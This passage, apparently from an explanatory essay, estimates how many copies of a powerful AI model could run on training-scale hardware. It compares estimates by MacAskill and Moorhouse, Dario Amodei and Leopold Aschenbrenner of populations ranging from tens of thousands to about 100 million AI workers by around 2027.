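The principle has held up, but the number depends on a training run far larger than any so far. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power supplies and other limits to stop the growth of training runs at around 2 × 10^29. In the example of a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the first population would be much smaller, equivalent to about 80,000 copies running for a year, though still larger than the human workforce that made the model.

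In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar estimate for a nearer date. He expects companies' clusters of chips to be large enough by about 2027 that the hardware used to train a powerful AI system could run millions of instances of it. Each would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software might slow it down. He assumes that the system has no body of its own but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The copies would therefore share the world's robots and laboratories, and the limit *S* / *s* would apply to the physical part of their work.

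Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known higher number in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by about 2027 the leading companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. The hardware may arrive on time. If OpenAI's capacity for 7 million workers in October 2025 quadrupled every year, as its computing power had been doing, it would pass 100 million before the end of 2027. It is more doubtful that those workers could do research, because copies of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested might well all give up on the hard part of the work.
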